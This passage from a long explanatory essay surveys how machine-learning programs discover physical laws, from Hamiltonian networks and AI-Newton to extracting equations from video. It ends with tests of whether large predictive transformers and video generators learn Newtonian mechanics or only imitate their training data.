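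They then applied the method to a question without a known answer. Dark matter gathers in clumps called halos, and cosmologists want to predict how much denser than average the matter is around a given halo. The data were 215,854 halos from one large simulation, with about 30 million links between neighbours. The extracted formula adds up the masses of nearby halos, giving less weight to distant ones. Its average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula designed by hand. It has seven adjustable constants to the hand-made formula's three, but with so many halos, its lower error is unlikely to come merely from fitting noise.

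An out-of-distribution test supports this. Cranmer and colleagues repeated the procedure without the densest fifth of the halos and obtained a formula of the same form. On the halos left out, the graph network's error rose from 0.063 to 0.142, while the formula's rose only from 0.081 to 0.089. This is one of the few cases in the field where a program found a formula nobody had written down before. However, the data came from a simulation, and the formula summarises the results of known physics rather than stating a new law.

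### Building in the conservation of energy

Lemos and colleagues did not measure how much worse their program would have done without its assumptions. Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski made a cleaner comparison in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2019). They trained pairs of networks on the same recordings, with a law of physics built into only one network in each pair.

Take a mass on a spring with position *q* and momentum *p*, in units where the mass and the stiffness are both 1. The true motion is

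d*q*/d*t* = *p* and d*p*/d*t* = −*q*.

An ordinary network learns the two rates separately. If it gets them slightly wrong, as *p* + 0.01*q* and −*q* + 0.01*p*, the energy ½(*q*² + *p*²) grows by 2 percent per unit of time, or about 13 percent with each full swing. A long forecast therefore spirals outwards.

A Hamiltonian network outputs a single number *H* instead, and the program calculates both rates from it using Hamilton's equations:

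d*q*/d*t* = ∂*H*/∂*p* and d*p*/d*t* = −∂*H*/∂*q*.

By the chain rule, *H* then changes at the rate

(∂*H*/∂*q*)(∂*H*/∂*p*) − (∂*H*/∂*p*)(∂*H*/∂*q*) = 0,

so it stays constant whatever function the network has learned. No choice of *H* can produce the faulty rates in the example. The network can still be wrong about the motion, but it cannot steadily gain or lose its own version of energy.

| System | Observations for training | Error in rates, ordinary / Hamiltonian | Error in energy, ordinary / Hamiltonian |
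|---|---|---|---|
| Mass on a spring, simulated | 750 | 0.037 / 0.036 | 0.17 / 0.00038 |
| Pendulum, simulated | 750 | 0.035 / 0.036 | 0.042 / 0.025 |
| Real pendulum | four-fifths of one recording | 0.0022 / 0.0060 | 0.39 / 0.014 |
| Two orbiting bodies, simulated | 8,000 | 0.000030 / 0.0000028 | 0.063 / 0.000039 |

All of this ran on a desktop computer, with 2,000 training steps for the first three systems and 10,000 for the orbits. The two networks predicted the spring's next instant equally well, but over long forecasts the Hamiltonian network's energy error was about 450 times smaller than the other network's. For two orbiting bodies, its energy error was about 1,600 times smaller, and its predicted rates of change were ten times more accurate. The networks differed little on the simulated pendulum, and both did badly with three orbiting bodies. Greydanus and colleagues kept the amount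 of data fixed, so these figures measure how much the added structure improved accuracy, not how much it reduced the number of observations needed.

The real pendulum, which Schmidt and Lipson had recorded in 2009, had a little friction. The Hamiltonian network assumes that energy is conserved, so it could not represent the energy lost to friction, and its error in predicting rates of change was nearly three times the ordinary network's. The assumption was only slightly false, but it made the network less accurate than the data allowed. Greydanus and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of the method and suggest modelling friction separately.

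It is also doubtful that Hamiltonian networks benefited from conserving energy. In *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) tested the method's ingredients one at a time on simulated chains of pendulums and springs. Among networks that forecast the motion equally well, Hamiltonian ones conserved the true energy no better than ordinary ones, since the quantity they hold constant can differ from the true energy. Training an ordinary network with a penalty for departing from Hamilton's equations brought no real benefit.

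Most of the gain came from a much weaker assumption, that velocity is the rate of change of position, so the network has to learn only the acceleration. Ordinary networks given this assumption performed nearly as well as Hamiltonian ones, and matched them on many systems. Hamiltonian networks still did better on pendulums described by angles, where the formula for the energy is much shorter than the formulas for the accelerations. On systems with friction, an ordinary network given the assumption did as well as a Hamiltonian one extended to handle friction, and used a fraction of the computation.

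Hamiltonian networks also need momentum as an input. *Velocity-Inferred Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2025) removes this requirement by estimating velocities from successive positions. But in its pendulum test, velocity could replace momentum because the mass and length were both 1.

### Programs that propose their own concepts

In all these experiments, people decided that mass, momentum or energy was a useful concept. AI-Newton, built by a group at Peking University's School of Physics, starts without these concepts. Its designers gave it 46 simulated mechanics experiments with noise added to the data, along with positions, times, and each experiment's geometry and settings.

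AI-Newton's knowledge base has three layers: symbols, concepts defined from the symbols, and laws that relate the concepts. It can define velocity from position and time, and acceleration from velocity. It chooses which experiment and concepts to work on next by balancing those that look promising against those it has seldom tried. It then looks for a relation that holds in that experiment and checks whether it also holds in others, perhaps with an extra term. A concept is worth keeping if it makes the laws simpler or more general.

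A simple case shows how mass could arise in this way. Suppose one ball stretches a hanging spring by 2 centimetres and another stretches it by 4. If a compressed spring then pushes the two balls apart on a smooth table, the first leaves twice as fast as the second, so stretch multiplied by speed is the same for both. The stretch measured in the first experiment simplifies the law for the second, so it seems to reflect a property of the ball itself. Physicists call this property mass, and they call mass times velocity momentum.

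According to *Machine Learning Meets High-Energy Nuclear Physics* (2026), a review of the wider field, AI-Newton arrived at Newton's second law, the conservation of energy and universal gravitation. It ended with an average of about 90 concepts and 50 general laws. AI-Newton went further than Lemos and colleagues' program, which had the second law from the start.

The review repeats the designers' description of AI-Newton as working from raw experimental data without prior physical knowledge. Schmidt and Lipson made almost the same claim in 2009, and both claims need similar qualifications. Known laws generated all of AI-Newton's data, so simple laws covering many experiments were certain to exist. People picked the 46 experiments, divided each scene into objects, and wrote both the language in which the program could define concepts and the rules by which it generalises. In the talk *AI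 Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Jian (2026), a member of the team, suggests combining AI-Newton with agents based on language models "for real discovery".

Such agents might make AI-Newton more flexible, but they would weaken the experiment. A language model's training text includes many discussions of mass and energy, so a system that relied on one could no longer show that a program can find these concepts without being given them.

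*Machine Learning Meets High-Energy Nuclear Physics* reports that the team now plans to apply AI-Newton to harder subjects such as quantum theory. Quantum experiments usually record only what goes in and what comes out, so the program would have to work out how the system evolves in between from far less information than a trajectory provides. Jian calls continuous, autonomous discovery in general "still an open issue".

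*Autonomous Discovery of Particle Physics Theories from Experimental Data* (2026) presents ALBERT, which proposes theories of particles and their interactions to fit precision measurements from LEP, a collider that ran at CERN until 2000. A transformer trained by trial and error writes the theories, and the researchers supply the rules of quantum field theory, which every proposal has to obey. Much like Newton's laws of motion in the graph network, these rules limit the form a theory can take, and the program works out the rest.

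LEP's data are a demanding test because much of the evidence in them is indirect. A particle too heavy for the collider to produce can still slightly shift the quantities measured there. But the Standard Model already accounts for those measurements, and decades of searches at colliders and in space have given no definite clue to what lies beyond it. ALBERT would probably need measurements that nobody has yet made to propose a better theory.

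## What does a machine need to find laws from video?

The pendulum program, AI Feynman and the solar-system network all started from tables of positions, angles or charges. Someone had already decided which quantities mattered and measured them. A webcam provides only pixel brightnesses. Even a 64-by-64-pixel colour picture contains 12,288 of these values, while four numbers (two for position and two for velocity) are enough to describe an object moving across it. *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* (2024) divides automated discovery into two steps and describes the first, identifying the state variables, as still challenging.

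For this task, the program has to locate the object and choose coordinates, and the video gives it no reason to prefer simple ones.

### Why accurate prediction is not enough

Suppose an object drifts to the right at a steady speed, so that its position *x* in successive frames is 1, 2, 3 and 4. Each position is twice the last one minus the one before. Now suppose a network records the cube of the position, *z* = *x*³, which gives 1, 8, 27 and 64. It can still redraw every frame, because the cube root of *z* gives back the position. It can also predict the next frame perfectly, but its rule is now

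*z*ᵢ = (2 × ∛*z*ᵢ₋₁ − ∛*z*ᵢ₋₂)³,

and the law of motion changes from d²*x*/d*t*² = 0 to

d²*z*/d*t*² = 2(d*z*/d*t*)² / (3*z*).

Any other reversible distortion would predict every possible frame equally well, so more footage cannot rule any of them out. But a symbolic regression program must find a much longer formula if it receives *z* instead of *x*, and with a more irregular distortion there may be no short formula.

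Udrescu and Tegmark argue in *Symbolic Pregression* (2020) that an ordinary network will end up with a complicated version by default, because complicated versions far outnumber simple ones. They call this the Alexander principle, after one author's child, who liked to carry out requests in the most complicated way the instructions allowed.

Luan, Liu and Sun (2022) give an example of this problem in *Distilling Governing Laws and Source Input for Dynamical Systems from Videos*. They simulated a mass on a spring whose acceleration was −*x* − 0.1 d*x*/d*t*, plus an unknown external force. An ordinary image-compressing network reconstructed the frames and predicted the next ones with tiny errors. But its equation for the horizontal motion included the terms −0.21*y* and 2.12*x*², which are not in the true equation.

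### A penalty on complicated motion

Udrescu and Tegmark's solution was to reward simple motion during training. They used three networks. An encoder compresses each frame into a few latent numbers, and a decoder redraws the frame from them. A predictor takes the latent numbers for two successive frames and estimates those for the next. It needs two frames because one does not show velocity. Training minimises the sum

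reconstruction error + *α* × prediction error + *β* × nonlinearity + *γ* × acceleration,

where *α*, *β* and *γ* set the importance of each part. The nonlinearity is zero if the next position is always the same weighted sum of the last two, plus a constant. The acceleration is zero if the object keeps moving in a straight line at a steady speed. In the example above, *x* incurs neither penalty and *z* incurs both.

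In an early version, the network reduced its prediction error by shrinking all its latent numbers until every prediction was nearly right. Udrescu and Tegmark stopped this by dividing the error by the distance the object had moved between frames.

These penalties are a form of prior structure. In four of the experiment's five tests, the object moved freely, fell under constant gravity, circled in a magnetic field or swung on a spring. These motions all obey linear rules, so the nonlinearity penalty favoured the right kind of law in those tests.

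### Why two coordinates required five dimensions

The object in the videos was a small rocket that moved in two dimensions without turning, so two latent numbers should have been enough. But with only two, the training got stuck. An untrained encoder maps the pictures onto the latent plane in folds, like a crumpled towel. To flatten the folds, training has to move some trajectories across others. Where they cross, two different pictures would have the same latent numbers, and the decoder could not redraw both. Crossing would therefore raise the reconstruction error, so training leaves the folds in place.

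Extra dimensions remove the obstacle. Two beads on a wire cannot change places, but on a tabletop one can go round the other. A theorem from knot theory gives the number of dimensions required: a *d*-dimensional surface cannot form a knot in *n* dimensions if

*n* > 3(1 + *d*)/2.

For a shoelace, *d* is 1, so it can't be knotted in four dimensions. The possible pictures of the rocket form a two-dimensional surface, so *d* is 2 and *n* must exceed 4.5, which makes five the smallest whole number that works.

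Udrescu and Tegmark therefore trained the networks with five latent numbers, then looked for the directions in which the results varied most. Two directions accounted for more than 90 percent of the variation. The network had mapped the pictures to points near a plane, and the position on that plane gave the two coordinates.

### From rocket pictures to equations

For each of the four linear motions, Udrescu and Tegmark simulated 100 to 150 clips of about 30 frames, with random starting positions and velocities. This gave 3,000 to 5,000 frames per motion, which they reduced from 1,000 pixels on each side to 64. The networks went through each set of frames 7,000 times. Their predicted frames were within about 2 percent of the true ones and looked almost identical.

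The fifth motion was a quartic oscillator, in which the pull towards the centre grows with the cube of the distance. Its law is not linear, so too strong a penalty on complexity would lead to a wrong answer. Udrescu and Tegmark first trained a network for 7,000 passes without the penalties, then trained 14 versions of it for another 3,000 passes each, with penalties ranging from 0.01 to 200. The errors hardly changed up to a setting of 50 and rose abruptly beyond it, so they used 50. The search took 49,000 passes, seven times as many as a linear motion needed.

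Each network still had its own coordinates, because shifting, rotating, stretching or slanting the axes leaves a linear law linear. Udrescu and Tegmark matched the five sets of coordinates by comparing where each encoder placed the same pictures. They estimated velocities and accelerations, gave these to AI Feynman, and then chose the axes that minimized the total length of the five equations. For example, moving the origin shortens d²*x*/d*t*² = 2.236 − *x* to d²*x*/d*t*² = −*x*. Tilting the axes by 45 degrees would have made the gravity equations shortest but complicated the others, so a single type of motion would not have been enough to find the usual axes.

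The equations matched those used in the simulations, apart from a small error in the strength of the quartic force. For gravity, the program found that acceleration is the same everywhere. It could not give the value in metres per second squared, because nothing in the pictures shows how long a metre is.

The method also worked on distorted pictures. Udrescu and Tegmark warped 3,000 frames of the rocket in a magnetic field, as a bad lens might, and the program recovered the same undistorted coordinates. In another test, they added up to ten smaller rockets at random places in each frame, and the program redrew the pictures without them. But all the videos were simulations of one main object that always looked the same, in front of a background that never changed.

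### Supplying the object's position

*Visual Physics* (Chari, Talegaonkar and colleagues, 2019) avoided the distorted coordinates by building in the idea that an object has a position. It used an existing object detector, trained on more than 100,000 labelled photographs. The detector draws a box around the object in each frame, and the centre of the box serves as the position. These boxes already solve most of the problem that Udrescu and Tegmark's encoder faced, although Chari and colleagues say they assume "no prior knowledge of physics, beyond a temporal stream of bounding boxes".

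A network compressed each trajectory into three numbers to capture how one throw differs from another. A second network used these numbers to work out where the object would be at another time. For tossed balls, two of the numbers varied with the horizontal and vertical launch velocities, and the third stayed constant because the throws differed in no other way. Eureqa, the successor to the 2009 pendulum program, then searched for a formula linking position, time and these numbers.

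Chari and colleagues simulated 600 tosses of 150 frames each (90,000 frames in total) and recovered the school formula with the right value for gravity. They also filmed 411 real tosses. The program found the right form again, but its value for gravity was off by about 7 percent. Part of the error probably came from the detector, which was less accurate on real footage, and part from air resistance. Some balls may also have moved towards or away from the camera. The program relies on a side view at a fixed scale, and a ball 7 percent further away appears to fall about 7 percent more slowly. Filming more tosses in the same way would not necessarily remove these errors, because not all of them average out.

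Random errors did less harm. In simulated tosses, Chari and colleagues added errors of up to 32 pixels (about 11 centimetres) to the positions, and the program still recovered a usable formula. It failed at 128 pixels (43 centimetres). They also reduced the number of clips from 500 to 200, the fewest they tried, which still amounted to 30,000 frames. With 200 clips, the latent numbers matched the true velocities closely, with a correlation of at least 0.95.

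The real footage also included 80 clips of an object turning in a circle, with 200 frames from each. Chari and colleagues trained the compressing network on simulations with the same frame rate and range of speeds as these clips, and used the real clips only afterwards. The program found the right kind of formula, but making the simulations required already knowing how the object moved.

Luan, Liu and Sun (2021), in *Uncovering Closed-form Governing Equations of Nonlinear Dynamics from Videos*, built position into the decoder. The decoder learns one picture of the object and one of the background, and draws each frame by pasting the object at the coordinates it receives. A distorted coordinate would put the object in the wrong place, so the network has to learn real positions. It also learns the origin and the size of the units. At the same time, a version of SINDy looks for an equation made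 from a list of possible terms.

For each of six systems, Luan and colleagues simulated between 64 and 256 clips of 201 to 1,001 frames, a total of about 38,000 to 103,000 frames per system. Each clip showed a small circle moving over a still picture. One of the systems was the Duffing oscillator, a spring that stiffens as it stretches:

d*x*/d*t* = *y*,

d*y*/d*t* = −0.1*y* − *x* − 2*x*³.

After 1,100 passes through 51,200 frames on a machine with four graphics processors, the program found the right four terms:

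d*x*/d*t* = 0.99*y*,

d*y*/d*t* = −0.15*y* − 1.02*x* − 1.85*x*³.

The large weights were close to the true values, but the friction term was 50 percent too strong. In another system, the two weakest terms were about twice as large as they should be. SINDy's weights for the Lorenz system were far more accurate, but in that case it had exact positions.

The program's accuracy depended on finding the positions and the equation together. When Luan and colleagues extracted the positions first and then looked for the Duffing equations, the equations they got had 11 false terms and lacked a true one. An earlier method by Champion and colleagues, which also learns coordinates and equations together, failed on the same videos. It requires each pixel's brightness to change smoothly, but the brightness jumps when a small object passes over the pixel.

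People still had to list the possible terms and choose whether the equation should involve velocities or accelerations. The camera had to face the motion squarely, with no tilt or distortion, and neither the object nor the background could change in appearance. The program also cannot represent an equation with a constant term, so it cannot find the law of a falling apple, whose acceleration is constant.

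In 2022 Luan and colleagues extended the method to two objects and to systems that an unknown outside force keeps pushing. It recovered both the equations and the force from simulated video. In one test it still worked after they added noise of less than half a percent of the brightness range to the images. But it still could not handle a moving background, a warped image or motion in three dimensions.

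### Counting variables without finding a law

*Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (2021) used footage of real double pendulums, flames and lava lamps, which is much closer to what a scientist might record. It appeared in a journal in 2022 as *Automated discovery of fundamental variables hidden in experimental data*. Chen, Huang and colleagues, including Hod Lipson, who worked on the 2009 pendulum program, tried to determine how many state variables the system in a video has. They did not try to find an equation.

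A network first compresses each moment of the video into a list of numbers, which is a point in a high-dimensional space. The points fill only a small part of that space. If they lie along a curve, doubling the radius around one point roughly doubles the number of neighbours inside it. On a surface the number grows roughly fourfold, and in a four-dimensional region roughly sixteenfold. The program can therefore estimate the number of variables from how fast the number of neighbours grows with the radius. A second network then compresses each moment to that many numbers.

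For known systems, the program's estimates were within one of the true number of state variables, according to Columbia Engineering. It gave 2.05 for a single pendulum, which has two, and 4.7 for the real double pendulum, which has four. Chen and colleagues rounded 4.7 to the nearest even number, four, rather than to five. They also got the right answer, six, for a simulated double pendulum with an elastic arm.

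Rounding to an even number is reasonable for a pendulum, because each angle is paired with a velocity. But someone has to know that the system's variables come in such pairs. The flow behind a cylinder, for example, needs three variables. Nobody has established how many variables describe fire, a lava lamp or an air dancer (the inflatable figure that flails outside car dealerships), so there was no way to check those estimates.

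Knowing the number of variables does not reveal how they change. The variables are not unique either, because any reversible mixture of the angles and velocities describes a pendulum just as completely. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (Huang, Cho and Chen, 2024) shows that, without further constraints, the learned variables often jump from one frame to the next even though the pendulum moves smoothly. These jumps make the variables' rates of change useless for finding an equation.

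Huang and colleagues penalised such jumps and trained another network to give the rate of change at every point. They could then find the state in which nothing changes, which the decoder drew as a pendulum hanging straight down. They used small movements around that state to estimate how fast the system naturally oscillates. The estimate was 5 percent too low for a single pendulum and 19 percent too high for a mass on a spring. A real double pendulum has two natural frequencies, and the estimates were 7 and 15 percent higher than the values from a calculation that ignores friction.

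This is useful information about a system that nobody has analysed, although Huang and colleagues say scientists should treat such results only as a starting point. The output is a network, not a formula. Schmidt and Lipson's equation for the double pendulum showed how gravity, mass and length enter the motion, so a physicist could apply it to a pendulum with longer arms. The network's variables have no names and do not separate those quantities.

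In Columbia Engineering's account of the 2022 work, the mathematician Qiang Du, who co-led it, asked, "What other laws are we missing simply because we don't have the variables?" So far the program has produced variables but no laws.

### Real footage since 2025

Recent systems often use networks already trained on other images to recognise or follow objects. *Physics-Grounded Motion Forecasting via Equation Discovery for Trajectory-Guided Image-to-Video Generation* (2025) combines an existing point tracker with symbolic regression to get an equation from a short clip. It was designed for controlled scenes in classical mechanics, and its search for formulas also benefits from earlier training. *Mimicking the Physicist's Eye* (2025) trains a vision and language model to propose a formula from plots of the motion and a table of trajectory data. A symbolic regression program then corrects the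 formula. The plots already show the relevant quantities, so this system does not have to extract them from video.

*Pixel2Phys* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses the multimodal language model GPT-4o to direct the whole process. GPT-4o plans the work, chooses a tool to extract variables, runs a SINDy-style search for equations and tests the result. If the test fails, it extracts the variables again or changes the search. Repeating these steps helps because good variables make the equation easier to find, and a roughly correct equation helps the program find better variables.

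For moving objects, Pixel2Phys uses Segment Anything, a network that Meta trained on 11 million photographs to outline objects. Li and colleagues tested Pixel2Phys on five simulated motions, fitting equations to the first 200 time steps and forecasting from there up to step 1,000. It found every true term in four of the five motions. It added no false terms for the two simplest motions, but nearly always added one for the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard model of self-sustaining vibration. With the same data, the 2022 method by Luan and colleagues found every true term in three motions and added more false terms than Pixel2Phys did.

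The fifth motion, a glider's, shows again that a method can forecast well without finding the law. Pixel2Phys did not find the correct equation, which contains trigonometric terms, and the equation it produced included three false terms. Its forecast still scored 0.9995 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Li and colleagues also used six real videos, each shorter than 300 frames. Four showed vortices forming behind an obstacle in a flow, and two showed a chemical mixture that keeps changing colour. Pixel2Phys reproduced these videos more accurately than the other methods, including a large video-generating model whose vortices looked realistic but drifted out of place. However, Li and colleagues fitted the equations to each whole video, then used them to reproduce the same video from its first frame. This tests whether a short equation can summarise the recording, but not whether the equation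 holds for data it wasn't fitted to.

They report further successes on real footage, including recovering gravitational laws from videos with cluttered backgrounds and parts of the standard equations of fluid flow from measurements of a real fluid. The fluid data are velocities at many points, so the program receives the relevant quantities directly. The same is true of four simulated chemical and physical patterns, where the brightness of each pixel was the quantity in the equation.

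### How this compares with three frames of an apple

| Motion | Footage | Structure supplied | Computation | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket under gravity, simulated | 3,000–5,000 frames | one unchanging object, preference for linear motion | 7,000 passes | constant acceleration |
| Tossed ball, simulated | 90,000 frames | trained object detector, side view | two small networks, then Eureqa | correct formula and gravity |
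| Tossed ball, real | 411 clips | trained object detector, side view | two small networks, then Eureqa | correct formula, gravity off by 7% |
| Duffing oscillator, simulated | 51,200 frames | position built into decoder, list of terms | 1,100 passes, four graphics processors | correct terms, friction 50% too strong |
| Van der Pol oscillator, simulated | 200 time steps | Segment Anything, list of terms | repeated rounds directed by GPT-4o | correct terms, usually one false term |

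Yudkowsky's three frames are a thousandth the size of the smallest rocket data set. They would give Udrescu and Tegmark's predictor a single training example, with two frames to predict from and one to check the prediction, and countless rules would fit that example perfectly.

However, the laws themselves require less data than these totals suggest. Once a program knows where the apple is, 15 webcam frames give its acceleration to within about 1 percent. Most of the thousands of rocket pictures therefore went towards learning to locate the rocket and describe its position simply. A superintelligence that already understood images could skip that stage, much as Pixel2Phys did by using Segment Anything. But Segment Anything was trained on 11 million photographs, so Pixel2Phys needed little new data partly because other people had already collected those photographs.

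Even the largest data set from Luan and colleagues would make less than an hour of video at 30 frames a second. Few scientists would object to needing an hour of video if a program could use it to find an unknown law of nature.

The larger gap between these experiments and Yudkowsky's claim is that, from a falling rocket and a tossed ball, the programs recovered only constant acceleration, the first step in his route from the apple to relativity. More throws would not have taken them further, and the simulated videos could not have revealed Newton's inverse-square law, because the researchers had programmed gravity to be constant.

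## Do large networks trained to predict motion learn the law behind it?

The designers of the programs that found laws in video built in a preference for simple motion, an idea of position or a list of terms. Many researchers hope that large networks can do without this help. A language model learns grammar and many facts by predicting the next word, so a network might learn mechanics by predicting a planet's next position or a video's next frame. Researchers call a network's internal picture of how things behave a world model. If prediction alone produced accurate world models, an AI could learn physical laws from existing recordings without anyone telling it what to look for.

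### Ten million solar systems

Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested this idea on planetary orbits in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and one to ten planets, with orbits shaped like those of known planets around other stars. The simulations included the star's gravitational pull on each planet but not the planets' pull on each other. The researchers recorded each system as a list of 1,000 positions, spaced either a week or six months apart, and divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins about 2 million kilometres wide. The full data set contained 20 billion numbers and included no velocities, masses or forces.

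The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters, about the size of the 2019 language model GPT-2, for 25 passes through the data on eight H100 processors. Its predictions of positions in new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation. One step ahead, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet stays where it is, and a hundred steps ahead it was roughly 1,000 times smaller.

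### The inductive-bias probe

Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network relied on Newton's mechanics by looking at how it learned something new. Many rules fit any small set of examples, so a learner's guesses about other cases depend on its existing tendencies, called its inductive bias. A physicist who saw a few values of an unknown quantity measured along an orbit would probably guess that the quantity depends on the planet's position, velocity and mass, because in Newton's mechanics these determine everything else. A network that had learned Newton's mechanics should make the same kind of guess.

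The researchers invented 100 quantities, each a simple function of the true positions, velocities and masses. For each quantity, they trained a copy of the network a little further on 100 examples and recorded its predictions for other orbits. If the network relied on the Newtonian state, every copy should have made nearly the same prediction for any two moments with nearly the same state. They also fitted simple models to the true state for comparison. The transformer often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

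They then asked for the force itself. After further training on the true forces at 1 percent of the points on the orbits in our own solar system, the network predicted the remaining forces poorly. In a larger test with 10,000 simulated systems, the researchers asked only for the strength of the force and ran PySR on five samples of 1,000 predictions. The right answer was *F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂/*r*². PySR returned five different formulas, including

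*F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)).

This formula does not contain the distance, and its right-hand side always lies between 0.54 and 1. The simulated orbits ranged from 0.3 to 42 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, a range over which the true force on a planet falls by a factor of almost 20,000. A crude comparison method, which was given the true state and used the two most similar training examples, led PySR to Newton's law in all five samples.

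Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. They may be reading too much into the formulas. All five samples were drawn at random from the same test set, the same network made the predictions, and PySR tends to fit noise when errors are large. The five formulas could be five fits to the same scattered errors, though none resembles an inverse-square law.

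The force depends on the planet's mass, which its own orbit barely reveals, but both tests compensated for this. In the solar-system test, the researchers rescaled each planet's forces so that the largest was 1, which removes the effect of mass. In the larger test, the training examples included two true forces from every test system. The researchers also trained another network on 10 million pairs of bodies with masses in the same range, so that each body visibly moved the other. PySR's formula for that network was *F* ∝ *m*₁/*e*ʳ, which is also wrong.

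They tried a smaller version of the force test on three language models that were among the best in mid-2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each prompt listed 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, but didn't label the values as forces. Anyone who suspected an inverse-square law could have calculated the other forces. In the published example, the first given value is 2.908 × 10⁻⁵ at a squared distance of 728.3. Multiplying the two gives 0.02118, and dividing that by the squared distance of the last position, 656.5, gives a force of 3.23 × 10⁻⁵ there.

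Most of the models' predictions were poor, although the training data for all three certainly covered Newton's law. A model can therefore fail this kind of test because it doesn't apply a law that it could state. The leading models of late 2026 are much stronger, so they might well do better.

### Predicting an orbit without a force

Newton's way to predict an orbit is to calculate the star's pull at each moment and update the planet's velocity and position. Kepler's way is to work out which ellipse the planet is following and how fast it goes round, and then continue along the curve. Its position on the ellipse comes from Kepler's equation,

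*M* = *E* − *e* sin *E*,

where *M* is an angle that grows steadily with time, *e* measures how elongated the ellipse is, and *E* gives the planet's place on it. The equation contains no force, and the star's mass matters only through the length of the planet's year.

For one planet and one star, the two methods give the same positions, so a network's accuracy on such orbits cannot show which one it uses. Vafa and colleagues' simulator produced its orbits by solving Kepler's equation. The difference matters for problems such as a falling apple or three stars pulling on one another, where knowing about ellipses is little help.

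Their experiments with the board game Othello show that a network can predict legal moves well without representing the whole board. Networks trained on lists of moves from 20 million games predicted a legal next move more than 99 percent of the time. When the researchers trained one such network further to reconstruct the board, it often got some of the pieces wrong, but the incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one.

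### A transformer that computes the force

*From Kepler to Newton* reports that three changes to a transformer's inputs and training can make it represent gravity. The first change concerned the 7,000 bins, which a transformer initially treats as unrelated words, so it has to learn from the data that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. In the network that Vafa and colleagues released, the learned order matched the true coordinates only roughly, with an *R*² of 0.86 (1 is perfect). Without accurate positions, the network could hardly calculate distances, let alone a force that depends on their squares.

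The researchers therefore entered the coordinates as ordinary numbers. With this change, each small error fed into the next prediction until the planet fell into its sun or flew away. They fixed this with the second change, adding random noise to the past positions during training.

The network now predicted orbits well, but mostly in Kepler's way. When it could use 100 past positions, the researchers could read the size and shape of the ellipse from its internal activity almost perfectly, with an *R*² of 0.998, compared with about 0.9 for the force. The third change limited the network to the last two positions. The *R*² then rose to 0.999 for the force and fell to about 0.9 for the ellipse.

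This is probably because a network given only the last two positions has to work out the acceleration to predict the next one. As with the three webcam frames, the two positions and the acceleration together determine the next position. The star's mass was the same in all these simulations, so the acceleration depended only on the planet's position.

Limiting the network to two positions is a form of prior structure, because it assumes that position and velocity determine what happens next. That is far less structure than Lemos and colleagues built into their graph network, but people who already knew Newton's laws chose it. They also had to know to look for force, and the network did not produce an equation.

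The version with 100 positions also made more accurate long-range forecasts, because fitting an ellipse to many points averages out noise. Anyone choosing between the two networks by forecast accuracy would have picked the one that represented the force less well.

These results support the objection that the inductive-bias probe may miss knowledge held in a form it doesn't test for. The network with the longer memory had learned something true about orbits, but it could still fail a test for Newtonian mechanics. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their probe can only test for a world model that the researcher specifies. However, reading the force from a network's activity shows only that the information is there, not that the network would use it on a new problem, which is what the probe tests.

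### Networks that copied their training videos

An earlier experiment with video also found that networks could predict motion without learning the law behind it. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) simulated a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding without losing energy, and a ball thrown sideways and falling. For each motion they made sets of 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million videos, with 32 frames per video. They trained networks with 22 million, 90 million and 310 million parameters on them, using 32 A100 processors and a ready-made component for compressing images. Each network received the first three frames, enough to show how fast the balls were moving, and generated the rest.

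Within the range of speeds and sizes used in training, more data and larger networks helped. For the ball moving at constant speed, the average error in its speed fell from 0.022 for the smallest network and data set to 0.012 for the largest. This was nearly as good as possible, because the method of measuring speed had an error of 0.010 even on the correct videos. Outside the training range, the largest network trained on the most data had an error of 0.427, about 35 times its error within the range. The middle-sized network did not improve steadily as the data increased a hundredfold, with errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358, and a network with 456 million parameters did no better.

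The law is that the ball keeps moving at the same speed, which is about as simple as a law can be. The largest data set contained 96 million frames, while Udrescu and Tegmark's program, which penalizes complicated motion, needed only a few thousand.

To see what the networks had learned instead, Kang and colleagues left gaps in the training data. One network was trained only on balls with speeds of 1 to 1.25 or 3.75 to 4 units. When it continued a video of a ball moving at a speed in between, the ball tended to speed up or slow down towards one of the two ranges. With a narrower gap, most predictions were correct. The networks also handled collisions at unfamiliar speeds if the training data included speeds on all sides of them, but made large errors beyond the edge of the training range.

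Another network trained on speeds from 2.5 to 4 tended to make slower balls speed up. After the researchers added mirror images of the training videos, a slow ball moving to the right sometimes turned round after the third frame and moved left. Kang and colleagues think the network was imitating the training video it treated as most similar, which was sometimes a mirrored one.

They also tested which features determined what a network treated as similar. After training on red balls and blue squares, a network had to continue videos of blue balls and red squares. In all 1,400 tests, the blue balls turned into squares and the red squares into balls. The researchers compared other pairs of features in the same way and found that colour, which has no effect on how a ball moves, had the most influence, followed by size, speed and shape.

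The networks did better at combining familiar things in new ways. In a more complicated simulation, each scene had a red ball and four of eight kinds of object, such as bars and jars, which allowed 70 combinations. Kang and colleagues trained a 456-million-parameter network on 6, 30 or 60 combinations, with 100,000 videos of each, and tested it on ten others. People judged 67 percent of its videos physically implausible after training on six combinations, 18 percent after 30 and 10 percent after 60. The researchers attribute the improvement to the greater variety of combinations, although the number of videos also increased tenfold.

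The project's web page, *How Far is Video Generation from World Model?*, describes another test in which the network also received the starting conditions of a collision as numbers or text. Outside the training range, adding the numbers made the errors slightly larger, and adding the text made them much larger. This suggests that the failures did not come from difficulty reading speeds from pixels.

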